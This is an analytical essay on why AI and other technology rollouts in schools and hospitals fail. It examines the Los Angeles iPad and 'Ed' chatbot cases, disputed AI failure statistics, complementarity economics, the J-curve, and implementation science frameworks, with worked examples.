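# Why AI rollouts in schools and hospitals fail without investment in how people work

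## What a failed rollout is

A rollout is the introduction of a technology across an institution or a system of institutions, from the purchase until staff use it routinely. Schools and hospitals have rolled out classroom computers, tablets, electronic patient records and, in the past few years, AI tools. The buyer, meaning the school system, hospital or health service that pays, often finds afterwards that pupils have learned no more and patients have fared no better. One explanation is that the buyer spent the money on the tool and too little on the training, staff time, coaching and redesigned routines it needed. Other possible explanations include a poor tool or the collapse of the provider, the company that makes or sells it. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing where a given rollout broke down.

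### Two purchases in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles Unified School District, the second-largest in the United States, has made two purchases that commentators often call failures. One was part of a plan to give every teacher and student an iPad with mathematics and English lessons from the publisher Pearson. The district's board approved a contract with Apple for the first phase in June 2013. The district hired a project director in July and began delivering devices in August. The first phase cost $50 million and covered 47 schools, where, according to LA School Report, the district gave iPads to 30,490 students and 1,360 teachers. Education Week (2015) estimated that the whole plan would cost $1 billion, including network upgrades, while *Learning from LAUSD's Failed iPad Program* (Winske, 2015) put the price at $1.3 billion.

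Within weeks, students at three high schools deleted the management software from 185 iPads, which got them past the web filter, and the district took back every device in those schools. It postponed the later phases and in August 2014 stopped buying under the Apple contract. It cancelled the programme that December, according to MacRumors' *Federal Review Blames Lack of Resources and Planning* (2015).

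According to Winske, reviewers from the US Department of Education concluded that the district had focused too much on the iPads and that its leaders had no cohesive vision for using them. The FBI investigated how the district had awarded the contracts and closed the case without charges.

The fullest account is *Evaluation of the Common Core Technology Project* (Margolin, Haynes and colleagues, 2014), a study of the first year by the American Institutes for Research. The district had paid for the programme with public bonds, and the committee overseeing them held that the money could buy devices but not professional development for teachers. The district had hired 14 former teachers as facilitators to help the schools, but under the bond rules they could work only with each school's leadership team, at most a tenth of its teachers. The vendors gave teachers two or three days of training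 at the start of the school year. The district did not add general funds that could pay for more training until June 2014, when the first year was over.

The second purchase was "Ed", a sun-shaped chatbot that the district launched in March 2024. It was supposed to tell students and parents about grades, lunch menus and bus times in several languages, and to write individual study plans (Education Week, 2024). AllHere, a young company, built it under a five-year, $6 million contract. Three months after the launch, AllHere's chief executive left and the company furloughed most of its workers. LA School Report found that the district switched Ed off because nobody remained at AllHere to supervise it. By then the district had paid about $3 million.

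A former AllHere engineering director then told the district's inspector general that the company had mishandled students' personal data (Keierleber, 2024, *L.A. schools probe charges its hyped, now-defunct AI chatbot misused student data*). The superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, responded in the Los Angeles Times (2024) that such conduct, if it had happened, would have breached the contract. *Lessons Learned About Bold Tech Initiatives From the LAUSD Chief’s Departure* (Peetz Stephens, Prothero and Vilcarino, 2026) reports that AllHere went bankrupt in September 2024, its former chief executive was charged with fraud two months later, the FBI searched Carvalho's home and office in February 2026, and he resigned that June. Carvalho denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors had not charged him with any crime when he resigned.

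More teacher training might have helped the iPad rollout, but it could hardly have saved Ed, which went offline because its provider, AllHere, ran out of staff. A closer look at AllHere's finances might have kept the district from buying Ed. The same district bought both products, and both are known as failures, but the cases have little else in common that would help the next buyer.

### From purchase to outcome

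A purchase has to lead to access, use, fidelity, changed practice and finally the outcome it is meant to improve. In the first-year data from the iPad schools, the same rollout looks very different depending on which of these steps is measured.

A rollout fails at the purchase stage if the buyer chooses the wrong tool, overpays, or signs with a provider that cannot deliver. It fails at the access stage if the tool is missing or broken when someone needs it, as Ed was from the summer of 2024. The iPads were more accessible, and Margolin and colleagues saw them in 79% of the classrooms they visited in programme schools.

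Use means how often people operate the tool and for how much of the intended work, and it is easy to overstate. In May and June 2014, 82% of student iPads in the 47 schools were "active", but an iPad counted as active if it had connected to the district's network at least once in 30 days. Observers who visited classrooms for 12 to 15 minutes at a time saw iPads in use in 48% of the observed classrooms in programme schools, and in three of the 15 programme schools they saw no iPad use at all. They visited in the last month of the school year, when some schools had already put the devices away, so 48% may be too low for the whole year.

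Fidelity, meaning how closely actual use matched what the designers intended or the trials tested, was far worse. Observers saw the Pearson lessons in only one of 245 classrooms, 192 of which were in programme schools. The evidence mostly points to problems with the product rather than reluctant teachers. School staff reported that parts of the curriculum were missing, log-ins failed and the application took too long to download, problems that training could not have fixed.

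Practice is what teachers, clinicians and other staff do in their daily work, and it can stay the same when their equipment changes. The most common use of technology in the classrooms visited was teaching the whole class at once. In 58% of those cases, the teacher was displaying a document or a set of problems, much as they would with an overhead projector.

The last link is the outcome, such as learning or survival. Margolin and colleagues did not try to measure it in the first year, when they studied leadership, use and teachers' views of the available support. The verdict that the iPad programme failed is therefore based on the earlier links. A rollout can also fail only at the last link, when staff use a tool as intended but outcomes do not improve because the tool does not do what its makers promised. Implementation science, the study of how institutions take up new methods, has more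 detailed frameworks for the middle of this chain.

Complementary investment is money or time spent on whatever else a tool needs to produce its benefits. In Los Angeles, the teacher training that the bonds could not fund was one such investment. Another example is a hospital that buys software to warn of sepsis, the body's life-threatening reaction to an infection. For the alerts to be useful, the hospital has to decide which nurse or doctor answers each one, free that person to reach the bedside, and settle what happens there. Support is the part of complementary investment that goes directly to staff as training, coaching, feedback and protected time. Complementarity is the further claim that the tool and support achieve more together than the sum of what each achieves alone. Testing it properly requires comparing the tool alone, the support alone, both and neither.

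### How researchers judge whether a tool worked

Tests use different scales, so researchers convert results to an effect size. They subtract the average score of the group without the tool from the average of the group that had it, then divide by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how spread out the scores are. If a test has an SD of 100 points and pupils with the tool score 20 points higher on average, the effect size is 0.20 SD. That would move a pupil from the middle of the ranking to about the 58th percentile. The same effect size can still mean different things, because a short test of exactly what the software taught tends to give a larger effect than a broad state examination. For outcomes such as death, hospital researchers usually compare rates instead.

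Gaps in access and use shrink a program's average effect. In a hypothetical school system, 80% of pupils have access to a program, half of those use it, and a fifth of the users use it as intended. Only 8% of pupils then get what the trials tested. If the program raises their scores by 0.20 SD and does nothing for anyone else, the average gain across the system is 0.016 SD, too small for most studies to detect. A useless program would produce much the same result, so a flat result alone cannot show that the rollout failed for lack of support.

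A randomised trial gives the tool to participants chosen at random. With enough participants, the groups with and without it are alike on average in everything else, measured or not, so a later difference too large to be luck must come from the tool or from whatever arrived with it. If the company running the trial also sends coaches, the trial measures the combined effect of the software and the coaches.

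A cluster-randomised trial assigns whole schools, wards or hospitals at random. Researchers use it when a change affects everyone in a place at once, or when colleagues would share it with each other. The trial is less precise because pupils in the same school resemble each other. With *m* pupils per school and a share *ρ* of the variation in scores lying between schools, precision falls by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. Twenty schools of 100 pupils, with *ρ* at 0.15, provide about as much information as 126 unrelated pupils, although the trial includes 2,000.

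Many buyers compare the same institution before and after the purchase. This method is cheap, but it credits the tool with everything else that changed in the meantime. In his resignation letter, Carvalho listed higher academic performance and lower chronic absenteeism among the achievements of his four years. Anyone comparing Los Angeles scores before and after March 2024 would risk crediting part of that gain to a chatbot that ran for about three months. The comparison can also make a tool look worse than it is, for instance when a hospital installs it just before a bad winter.

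### Where the 95% and the 80% come from

Discussions of AI rollouts often cite two failure rates. The more famous comes from *The GenAI Divide*, in which Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) wrote that 95% of organisations were getting zero return on generative AI. They published the report under the name of Project NANDA, a group linked to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that works on infrastructure for AI agents. They interviewed people from 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects.

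The 95% figure comes from subtracting a 5% success rate for AI tools that firms build or buy for one specific task. Of the organisations studied, 60% had looked into such tools, 20% had piloted one and 5% had successfully put one to work. The 95% therefore includes the 80% of organisations that never ran a pilot. Wiblin (2026), a podcast host who criticised the study, pointed out that a quarter of those that ran a pilot succeeded. In the same data, the rates were higher for general-purpose chatbots, which 50% had piloted and 40% had implemented.

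Challapally and colleagues also define success in two ways. In one passage, a tool is successfully implemented if users or executives reported a marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit. In their appendix, success is deployment beyond the pilot with measurable performance indicators, and they measured returns six months after the pilot. They concede that six months may be too short and that the figures rest on interviews, not company records. Wiblin reckons that the 5% represents two or three firms, and notes that all four authors work on the kind of agent technology they recommend as the remedy. His objections seem right, but his own figure, a quarter of the organisations that ran pilots, also represents only two or three firms out of about ten.

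The study also gives weak support to the view that AI fails for lack of training. Challapally and colleagues name tools that do not learn from feedback as the core barrier, and later call organisational design the dominant one, while the people they surveyed ranked unwillingness to adopt new tools highest. Their list of sectors leaves out schools and groups healthcare with pharmaceuticals. The combined score for those two reflects factors such as shifts in market share and the growth of new AI firms, and does not consider patients.

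The other figure, that 80% of AI projects fail, is usually attributed to RAND, an American research institute. RAND's researchers took the number from earlier work, as ITPro reported, and interviewed 65 data scientists and engineers about why projects go wrong. *Why AI Readiness Is an Organizational Learning Problem, Not a Technology Purchase* (2026) reports that 84% of the interviewees from industry named leadership failures as the primary cause. Interviewees also pointed to poor data, using new technology for its own sake, too little spending on deployment infrastructure, and problems that AI could not yet solve. These interviews are useful evidence from people who build AI systems, but builders are probably quicker to blame their managers than themselves. Teachers and nurses, who have to work with the finished product, might well have given different reasons.

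Similar numbers were circulating years earlier, with no better evidence. Kahn's 2022 profile of a chief executive whose company sells AI software, *Want your company's A.I. project to succeed?*, mentioned surveys in which business leaders put the failure rate at 83% to 92%. The often-quoted 85% may come from misreading a forecast about errors as one about failed projects. Packt's *Avoiding AI failure* tentatively traces it to a 2018 forecast by the consultancy Gartner that 85% of AI projects would deliver erroneous outcomes through 2022 because of bias in data, algorithms or teams.

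Calculating a comparable rate for schools would require districts to define success, and some that are already buying AI tools have not. Dayton, Ohio, paid SchoolAI $72,600 in one school year for several tools, including a chatbot named Jordan that gets students at an alternative school to talk by asking them for advice. The consultant who helped design and evaluate the experiment told NPR's *Welcome to the 'Wild West' of AI in schools* (2026) that whenever he tried to measure the results concretely, he could find out only how students and staff felt about it. The district renewed the contract for $78,650. Wichita, Kansas, has not found a measure either, so it has held off on any large-scale rollout of AI tools for students.

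## The case that technology pays only when work changes

Economists made the case for complementary investment by studying factories and offices, long before schools could buy chatbots. They wanted to explain why so much spending on computers had produced so little. In American service industries, computer investment per white-collar worker rose several hundred per cent between 1977 and 1989, while output per worker hardly changed. In 1987, Robert Solow remarked that the computer age showed up everywhere except in the statistics on productivity, meaning the output an organisation gets from a given amount of labour and equipment.

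### What electricity did to factories

In 1990 the economic historian Paul David answered Solow with the history of electric power. As Pethokoukis recounts in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (2023), David pointed out that Edison had a working electric lamp in 1879 and central power stations in 1881. Yet in 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories.

A steam-powered factory ran on one large engine, which turned overhead shafts and belts connected to every machine. The first owners to electrify mostly swapped the engine for an electric motor and kept the shafts. Later, under "group drive", several motors each turned a section of shafting. Builders could drop the shafts only with "unit drive", which gave each machine its own motor. They could then put up lighter, single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order of the work. Materials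 moved faster, and managers could rearrange one department without stopping the whole plant.

David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, report that American manufacturing output per unit of capital and labour grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929, after about three decades of growth below 1% a year. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major industry groups. Over the same decade, electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% to nearly 80%.

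This history is weaker support for staff training than many people assume. David thought the owners who waited had a good reason, since replacing a steam-era factory that still worked did not pay. The missing complements were new buildings and architects and engineers who knew how to design them, which no single factory owner could have supplied. David and Wright also reject a purely technological explanation. Mass immigration from Europe ended after 1914, industrial wages rose 50% to 70% faster than prices in a decade, and employers became more selective in hiring and keener to keep their workers. Regional utilities were also selling cheaper power. We therefore cannot tell from the 1920s how much redesigned factories would have achieved without these other changes.

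### Why changing one thing at a time can fail

Paul Milgrom and John Roberts developed the theory behind this argument. Their 1990 article *The Economics of Modern Manufacturing* modelled the shift from mass production to flexible firms that make many products and respond quickly to customers. *Complementarities and Systems* (1994) defined complements as activities for which doing more of one raises the return from doing more of the others.

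An organisation can get stuck when many of its parts are complements, because each change managers try by itself makes performance worse, even though making all the changes together would improve it. Reformers can rarely change everything at once, so performance may fall at first and managers may abandon the reform. Milgrom and Roberts used this to explain why foreign firms that copied single elements of Japanese management often had little success.

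*Beyond Computation* (2000), by Brynjolfsson and Hitt, describes the best-known example, a medical products manufacturer that researchers called MacroMed. The company bought computer-controlled machinery to make a wider range of products. It also stopped paying by the piece and let workers schedule the machines. The results still fell well short of what managers expected, because workers kept their old habits. One well-meaning worker said the key to productivity was to avoid stopping the machine to change products. This had made sense with the old equipment but defeated the purpose of the new machines, which were flexible enough that workers could run them much like the old ones.

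MacroMed's managers eventually installed the equipment at a new site with young, handpicked employees who knew little of the old routines. Productivity rose so much that the managers had the factory windows painted black to keep competitors from looking in. The case shows how hard it can be to change routines, but the company solved the problem by choosing different workers, and a hospital cannot replace its nurses and patients and start again at a new site.

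Sometimes the supplier can do the reorganising. Sales representatives at Baxter, a hospital supplier, wrote out orders by hand. Each order cost $25 to $35, and a large hospital could generate 50,000 a year. Baxter computerised the ordering, then used the stock data to design hospitals' stockrooms and refill them automatically. The system cost about $30 million up front and $3 million a year to run, and saved Baxter $10 million to $15 million a year. Hospitals carried less stock and were less likely to run out. Their staff gave up a task instead of learning a new one, which probably made the change easier. However, the benefits were in logistics, not in patients' health.

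### How to test for complementarity

The theory leads to a simple test. Let f(tool, support) be the outcome, with 1 for present and 0 for absent, so that f(1,0) is the outcome with the tool and no support. The two are complements if

f(1,1) − f(0,1) > f(1,0) − f(0,0)

The left side is what the tool adds when staff have support, and the right side is what it adds when they do not. Rearranging gives f(1,1) − f(1,0) > f(0,1) − f(0,0), so support also adds more when staff have the tool. The general definition in Milgrom and Roberts reduces to the same inequality when there are only two yes-or-no choices.

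Suppose a school system is considering reading software at $30 per pupil and coaching for teachers at $50 per pupil. It values each gain of 0.01 SD at $10 per pupil. The table gives three invented sets of results, measured against pupils who get neither. The net value per pupil is in brackets.

| Case | Tool only | Support only | Both | Tool adds without support | Tool adds with support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
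| True complements | 0.02 SD (−$10) | 0.04 SD (−$10) | 0.15 SD (+$70) | 0.02 SD | 0.11 SD |
| Support does all the work | 0 SD (−$30) | 0.12 SD (+$70) | 0.12 SD (+$40) | 0 SD | 0 SD |
| Tool works alone | 0.10 SD (+$70) | 0.02 SD (−$30) | 0.12 SD (+$40) | 0.10 SD | 0.10 SD |

If the software and coaching are true complements, each loses $10 per pupil alone, but together they gain $70. A district that tried the software without coaching would see it fail and might cancel it when it should have added coaches. If coaching produces all the gains, the district should hire coaches and skip the software, which would cost another $30 without raising scores. If the software works without coaching, adding coaching raises scores by another 0.02 SD, which is worth $20 but costs $50.

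A trial that compared both with neither would find a gain of 0.12 to 0.15 SD in all three cases. The provider could truthfully advertise that gain even if the software did nothing. Even when the two are complements, the decision to buy them depends on price. If the software in the first case cost $120 per pupil, the full package would cost $20 more per pupil than its benefits are worth, and the district should buy neither.

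Properly testing whether the gain depends on having the tool and the support together takes a very large trial. In the first case, the combined gain is 0.15 SD, but only 0.09 SD of it depends on having both. If pupils' scores were independent of each other, a trial with two equal groups would need about 1,400 pupils for an 80% chance of detecting the combined gain at the usual 5% significance level. A trial with four equal groups would need about 15,500 pupils for the same chance of detecting the 0.09 SD. A real trial would probably assign whole schools, so it would need still more.

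### Evidence from firms that bought computers

The evidence on computers comes from statistics on firms that made their own choices, because no one has randomly assigned large companies to reorganise. Brynjolfsson and Hitt analysed more than 600 firms from 1987 to 1994. When they compared changes over a single year, the measured benefits of computers roughly equalled their costs. Over longer periods, the benefits were two to eight times larger. They suggest that the short-run figure reflects the computers alone, while the long-run figure also includes the effects of the reorganisation that followed.

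Stock prices support a similar conclusion. Among the largest American firms, each dollar of computer capital was associated with $5 to $20 of extra market value. Brynjolfsson and Hitt infer that for every dollar of computers, the typical firm had built up $4 to $19 of other assets that did not appear on its balance sheet, such as new software, redesigned processes and more skilled staff.

With Timothy Bresnahan, they also surveyed about 400 large firms on how they organised work. Firms with more computers gave more authority to individuals and teams and had better-educated staff. Firms in the top half for both computer investment and decentralisation were 5% more productive than firms in the top half for only one. The test also requires firms in the top half for neither, which this comparison leaves out. A result that fits the test better is that the same percentage increase in computers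 went with a 13% larger rise in output in decentralised firms than in the median firm.

Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen later added management to the list of complements. They found that American multinationals in Europe got more output from their computers than other multinationals did, mainly because they managed people more toughly, for example by rewarding and promoting the best performers. Workplaces also got more from their computers after American firms took them over, but not after other multinationals did. The takeovers are better evidence than a comparison of firms, although American buyers may have picked workplaces with more room to improve.

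All these results could partly reflect good managers, who might buy computers, delegate decisions and run profitable firms without any one of these causing the others. One study that Brynjolfsson and Hitt cite found that factories with advanced equipment had often been more productive before they installed it. When Brynjolfsson and Hitt tried to correct for such problems, the estimated benefit of computers usually rose, which is somewhat reassuring. But in *An Empirical Framework for Testing Theories About Complimentarity in Organizational Design*, Susan Athey and Scott Stern showed that several standard tests for complementarity can share the same bias, so agreement among the tests is weaker evidence than it looks. Their proposed remedy requires something that changes which practices firms adopt but is unrelated to how well those practices would suit them. Researchers rarely have this outside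 a randomised trial.

### Why results may get worse before they get better

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson proposed the J-curve, a pattern in which measured performance dips after a firm adopts a technology and rises later. This happens partly because accountants record a new server as an asset but record the money spent on having staff redesign their work only as a cost, even if the new routines will be useful for years.

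Suppose a firm has 100 workers who produce $10 million of services a year, or $100,000 each. It buys an AI system, and for a year ten of the workers do nothing but redesign how the firm will use it.

1. In that year, the other 90 workers produce $9 million of services. Measured output per worker falls by 10%, to $90,000.
2. The ten workers have also produced something, a set of new routines worth perhaps $1 million. If the accounts included it, total output would still be $10 million and productivity would not have fallen.
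3. When the redesign is finished, all 100 workers return to serving customers and produce $11.5 million of services. Measured output per worker is now 15% above where it started.
4. That rise overstates the improvement, because part of the $11.5 million is the return on the routines. The accounts never recorded them as an asset, so the extra output seems to come from nowhere.

Accounts generally understate a firm's productivity growth while its investment in such hidden assets is growing faster than its stock of them, and overstate that growth later, when the firm relies on the stock it has already built.

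The dip can also be a real loss of productivity. If nurses leave the ward for training, patients may wait longer, and no change in accounting would shorten the wait. *AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025) describes the J-curve this way, as a temporary loss of efficiency while a firm adjusts. Unlike an accounting dip, which ends when the reorganising does, a real loss ends only if the new way of working is better than the old. Early on, a rollout that will eventually succeed can look exactly like one that never will, so long-run records from hospitals and school laptop programmes are important.

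### What studies of firms adopting AI have found

The most direct evidence that productivity dips after AI adoption comes from work by Kristina McElheran and colleagues (2025) with US census data. Zeng, Wang and Sun (2025) report in *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity* that productivity fell by 2% after firms adopted AI. Wang and colleagues add that the manufacturers in that research recovered as they invested in data systems, retraining and redesigned processes. The firms chose whether to make those investments, so some of the recovery may reflect which firms were able to invest.

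Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, looked for the same pattern in 510 large American companies from 2016 to 2025. They used a language model to score each company's AI adoption from its annual filings, on a scale from 1 (no current use) to 5 (AI at the core of the business). In 2025, 11% of the companies scored 5 and 10% scored 4. Among technology companies, the average profit margin was 14.4% at a score of 1, 12.4% at 3 and 17.4% at 5. These averages form a J shape, but they compare groups of companies at different stages and do not follow one company through a dip and recovery.

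The scoring is also a problem because a company earns a 5 if AI is central to its strategy and financial performance, so the top group includes firms that already make money from AI. Only 19 companies outside the technology sector reached that level, too few for a useful comparison. Yu and colleagues found no relationship between adoption and revenue per employee, their measure of productivity, and describe all their results as correlations. If deep adoption had already reorganised work for the better, there would probably be some sign of it in revenue per employee, though that is a crude measure.

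Zeng and colleagues tested complementarity using listed Chinese companies from 2016 to 2022. They measured each company's AI capability from its disclosures, hiring and assets, and the spread of AI through its technical field from how often patents in that field also covered AI. Companies in fields where AI had spread further invested more in it and gained more productivity from each unit of capability. The results held when the researchers used local government AI policies to isolate differences in adoption that the companies had not chosen. This is stronger evidence than a plain correlation, as long as those policies did not help companies in other ways. The complement came mainly from academic advances outside the company, and companies that changed direction on their own contributed little to it. A hospital in the same position might do better to wait for AI to spread through its field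 than to train its staff.

Wang and colleagues used more than 460 million job records to follow AI specialists moving among about 16,000 American firms. Firms became more productive after hiring these specialists from companies that had few layers of management and experimented quickly, but gained little when they hired from other companies. The pattern held after several statistical corrections, including one based on how strictly each state enforces agreements that stop employees from joining competitors. This suggests that people learn how to make AI useful from the way their employer organises work. But these specialists build AI systems, and teachers and nurses, who only use them, may learn differently.

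Some recent research assumes that AI and investment in how people work are complements, but doesn't test this. In *Adopting AI in Practice Does Not Guarantee the Productivity Boost* (2026), Cho, Kim and Kim multiply AI's contribution by a factor between 0 and 1 that represents how well the organisation uses it. At zero, AI contributes nothing, however good it is. They offer no new data, and one experiment they cite suggests the opposite. Generative AI raised the productivity of customer support workers by 15% on average and by about 36% among novices, but did little for the most experienced. If experience does some of what training does, AI partly substituted for training in that job.

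### The argument, premise by premise

Applied to schools and hospitals, the economists' case depends on five claims.

1. People build their routines around the tools they have, so a new tool often fits the old routines badly. The history of factories supports this well.
2. Staff keep the old routines unless someone spends time and money on changing them. MacroMed is a vivid example, although it also suggests that money and good intentions may not be enough.
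3. The tool adds more where practice has changed than where it has not. This is complementarity, and most of the evidence from firms is consistent with it, but nearly all of that evidence is observational.
4. Buyers spend too little on the change. Accounting rules give firms one reason, since a redesign lowers this year's profit and creates no visible asset. Los Angeles had another, because its bond money could buy iPads but not teacher training. Neither shows that most buyers underspend, and some may have judged correctly that the tool was not worth the effort.
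5. Had buyers spent more, the failed rollouts would have succeeded. The evidence for this is the weakest. It requires that the tool was good enough, that the institution could make the change and that better practice would have reached pupils or patients.

The fifth claim also applies lessons from private companies to services that work differently. A company that reorganises badly can lose customers or close, which leaves better-organised firms in the statistics. A failing school usually stays open, and its staff have less freedom to change its timetable or class sizes. But schools and hospitals depend so heavily on what their staff do that working practices might matter even more there than in a factory.

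### What would prove the claim wrong

A sceptic can object that no outcome could prove this explanation wrong. Its defenders can say that a successful rollout had enough support, and that a failed one had too little or that the institution is still at the bottom of the J-curve. A provider can use the same reasoning to blame customers for every disappointing result, because the list of possible complements has no natural end. *The Whole Is More Than the Sum of Its Parts*, a review of research on complementarities in organisations, recommends that future studies examine larger sets of organisational elements. That may give a truer picture of how organisations work, but it also adds possible excuses for a failed rollout.

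The objection applies to the explanation as people often use it, but not to complementarity as the test defines it. A four-group trial can refute the claim for a particular tool and kind of support. If the tool adds as much without support as with it, the two are not complements. Some trials in schools and clinics have tested part of this directly by comparing the same technology with and without support for staff.

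The claim can be refuted in an ordinary rollout only if the buyer and the provider write down beforehand what support the tool needs, in hours of training and coaching and in specific changes to routines, and then check whether staff received it. If staff received the support and used the tool as intended, but the outcome did not change, lack of support cannot explain the result and the tool is the more likely cause. Neither condition held in the Los Angeles iPad programme, so its first year is little evidence of what full support would have achieved.

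A hospital that expects a J-curve should say how deep the dip will be, how long it will last and what the hospital is building in the meantime. Without that investment, there is no reason to expect a recovery, and if the recovery is postponed year after year, that counts against the theory.

A buyer could also randomly assign schools different amounts of support, for example 10 hours of coaching per teacher in some and 40 in others. If results improve no more at 40 hours than at 10, calling for 60 is hard to justify without a new reason. If the software raises scores only when every teacher has a coach in the room every day, supporters of the theory may be right that it works with enough support, but a district that cannot afford those coaches still has no reason to buy it.

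## What implementation science says happens between purchase and outcome

Anyone who blames a failed rollout on a lack of support needs to know what help staff received and how they used the tool. Implementation science addresses these questions by studying how ordinary schools, clinics and hospitals take up practices that worked in trials, and whether they keep them going. Most of its evidence concerns clinical guidelines, health programmes and teaching methods, and work on AI is more recent.

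*Implementation Matters* (Durlak and DuPre, 2008) describes four stages that a new programme has to pass through: people hear about it, an organisation decides to try it, staff carry it out for a trial period, and the organisation keeps it going. Many communities never hear of an effective programme, only some of those that do will try it, many run into problems carrying it out, and few keep it, even if it did well as a demonstration. A purchase takes a technology through the first two stages, but paying for more licences does little to help staff carry it out or the organisation keep it going.

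### What the main frameworks are for

Researchers use several frameworks to decide what to look at in the steps between purchase and outcome. A hospital that has bought software to warn of sepsis could use each framework for a different purpose.

The Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research (CFIR) is a checklist of things that may help or hinder a rollout, which researchers call determinants. Laura Damschroder and colleagues published it in 2009 and revised it in 2022. Its five domains are the innovation, the outer setting (laws, funding and partners), the inner setting (the organisation's equipment and culture), the individuals involved, and the process of implementation. A researcher using CFIR would ask nurses whether the sepsis warnings are accurate enough to trust, whether it is clear who is liable for a missed case, whether the software works with the patient records, whether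 they understand the risk score, and whether anyone planned the launch. The checklist is thorough, but it does not show which determinant matters most in a particular hospital.

Trisha Greenhalgh and colleagues built the NASSS framework (nonadoption, abandonment, and challenges to scale-up, spread and sustainability) in 2017 to explain why so many health technologies fade after a promising start. Its users rate seven areas as simple, complicated or complex: the illness, the technology, its value, the people expected to use it, the organisation, the wider health system, and how all of these change over time. In the cases the team studied, technologies that were complex in several areas rarely became routine. Sepsis software would probably rate as complex in several areas, because the illness is hard to recognise and moves fast, the warnings draw on data from several systems, and the response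 involves ward nurses, doctors and sometimes intensive care. Training can't make the disease simpler, so a hospital that did this exercise before buying might start with one ward or choose an easier task for its first AI tool.

Normalisation process theory, by Carl May, Tracy Finch and colleagues, describes how a practice becomes so ordinary that nobody thinks of it as new. They divide the work this takes into four kinds. Nurses have to make sense of the warnings and see how they differ from the checks they already do ("coherence"). They have to accept that answering a warning is part of their job ("cognitive participation"). They then have to work with doctors and pharmacists to fit the response into the working day ("collective action"), and later judge whether the warnings are worth the interruptions and adjust ("reflexive monitoring"). A single training session before launch helps mainly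 with the first. The theory resembles the economists' argument about old routines, but it describes the work of changing them in more detail.

RE-AIM (reach, effectiveness, adoption, implementation and maintenance) and Proctor's implementation outcomes are frameworks for deciding what to measure. *Comparing multi-level and system-level strategies for the sustainability-implementation phase* (2026) shows why it helps to measure such outcomes separately. It reports a trial of ways to sustain collaborative care, in which primary care clinics work with mental health staff. The trial counted patients who started the care separately from patients who kept using it, and tracked fidelity in a subset of the clinics. A single count of patients would not have distinguished the two groups.

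In 2011 Enola Proctor and colleagues listed eight implementation outcomes: acceptability, adoption, appropriateness, feasibility, fidelity, cost, penetration (how far a practice has spread through an organisation) and sustainability. They distinguished these from service and patient outcomes. The sepsis software could do well on all eight without saving any lives if it mostly flagged patients whom the nurses had already spotted.

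### How little of a trial's effect can survive

Suppose a trial found that the sepsis software cut deaths among patients with serious infections from 15% to 12%, which is 30 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. In the trial, every nurse had training, used the software and acted on its warnings. A hospital then buys the software and trains 70% of its nurses. Of those, 60% use it, and they act on half of its warnings. If patients benefit only when all three things happen, the shares multiply, as they did in the hypothetical school system.

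| Step | Share that gets through | Share of the trial's effect left | Deaths prevented per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the trial | | 100% | 30 |
| Training reaches the nurse | 70% | 70% | 21 |
| The nurse uses the software | 60% | 42% | 12.6 |
| The nurse acts on the warning | 50% | 21% | 6.3 |

The hospital has lost 79% of the benefit, even though none of the three shares looks disastrous. It would also struggle to detect the remaining 21%. A study with two equal groups would need about 99,000 patients for an 80% chance of detecting the hospital's effect, compared with about 4,100 for the trial's.

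Fixing one step helps less than improving all three. If the hospital trained every nurse and changed nothing else, it would get 30% of the full effect and prevent nine deaths per 1,000 patients. Raising all three shares to 90% would prevent nearly 22.

The calculation is only approximate. Nurses may ignore mostly the false alarms, in which case acting on half of the warnings could keep much more than half of the benefit. The benefit could also be less than half, because the keenest nurses tend to use a new tool first and may be the ones who would have caught the sepsis anyway. No trial achieves perfect use, either. If the trial's nurses acted on only 80% of warnings, the trial's result already includes that loss. The hospital's 50% is then 62.5% of the use in the trial, and 26% of the effect survives overall. A buyer therefore needs to know how much the staff in the trial used the tool, as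 well as how well it worked.

### Evidence that implementation matters

Durlak and DuPre collected the evidence on prevention and health programmes for children and teenagers, such as mentoring, drug education and anti-bullying campaigns. They mainly asked whether the quality and amount of implementation affected results. They found reports on 542 programmes up to the end of 2006, 483 of them from five earlier meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many others).

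All five reviews found larger effects where programmes were better implemented or monitored. Among 59 mentoring programmes, those that monitored their own implementation had an average effect size of 0.18, against 0.06 for those that reported no monitoring. Anti-bullying programmes with monitoring had twice the effect of those without. In 143 studies of drug prevention, well-implemented programmes had effect sizes 0.34 larger than poorly implemented ones. In 221 studies of school programmes against aggression, implementation mattered more than any other programme feature.

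However, nobody assigned these programmes at random to good or bad implementation. An organiser careful enough to monitor a mentoring scheme may also recruit better mentors. Staff may also put more effort into a programme when they see it working, so the better results may have caused the better implementation.

In a study of 46 unpublished drug prevention programmes, the average effect was only 0.02, and at 21 sites the young people in the programme ended up using more drugs than the comparison group. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate that the effect would have been 0.24 if staff had delivered every programme consistently and intensively and the comparison group had received no other drug prevention services. Durlak and DuPre conclude that the programmes would have been 12 times more effective. That multiple is large partly because the starting figure was almost zero.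 Part of the gain also comes from assuming the comparison group received no other services, and a school can't improve its own programme that way.

Durlak and DuPre report that comparison schools almost always provide some services of their own, and they are right that comparison groups need monitoring. The same problem can arise when a school buys AI tutoring software, because pupils without it may be using a free chatbot at home.

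The evidence for teacher coaching is much stronger, because researchers have often assigned it at random. A coach watches a teacher at work and gives individual feedback, usually several times over a year. *The Effect of Teacher Coaching* (Kraft, Blazar and Hogan, 2018) pooled 60 studies, 56 of them randomised trials and 55 from the United States. Coaching improved teaching by 0.49 SD, as rated by observers who did not know which teachers had a coach. It raised pupils' test scores by 0.18 SD, or 0.12 SD on state examinations. Most of the evidence is about reading. The estimate for mathematics was 0.04 SD, based on only five studies, and could easily be due to chance.

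These trials mostly tested coaching without any new technology and compared it with the usual training. They show what support alone can achieve, but provide little evidence on whether it makes a tool work better. They also did not isolate the effect of coaching, since 90% of the programmes combined it with something else, such as workshops or teaching materials.

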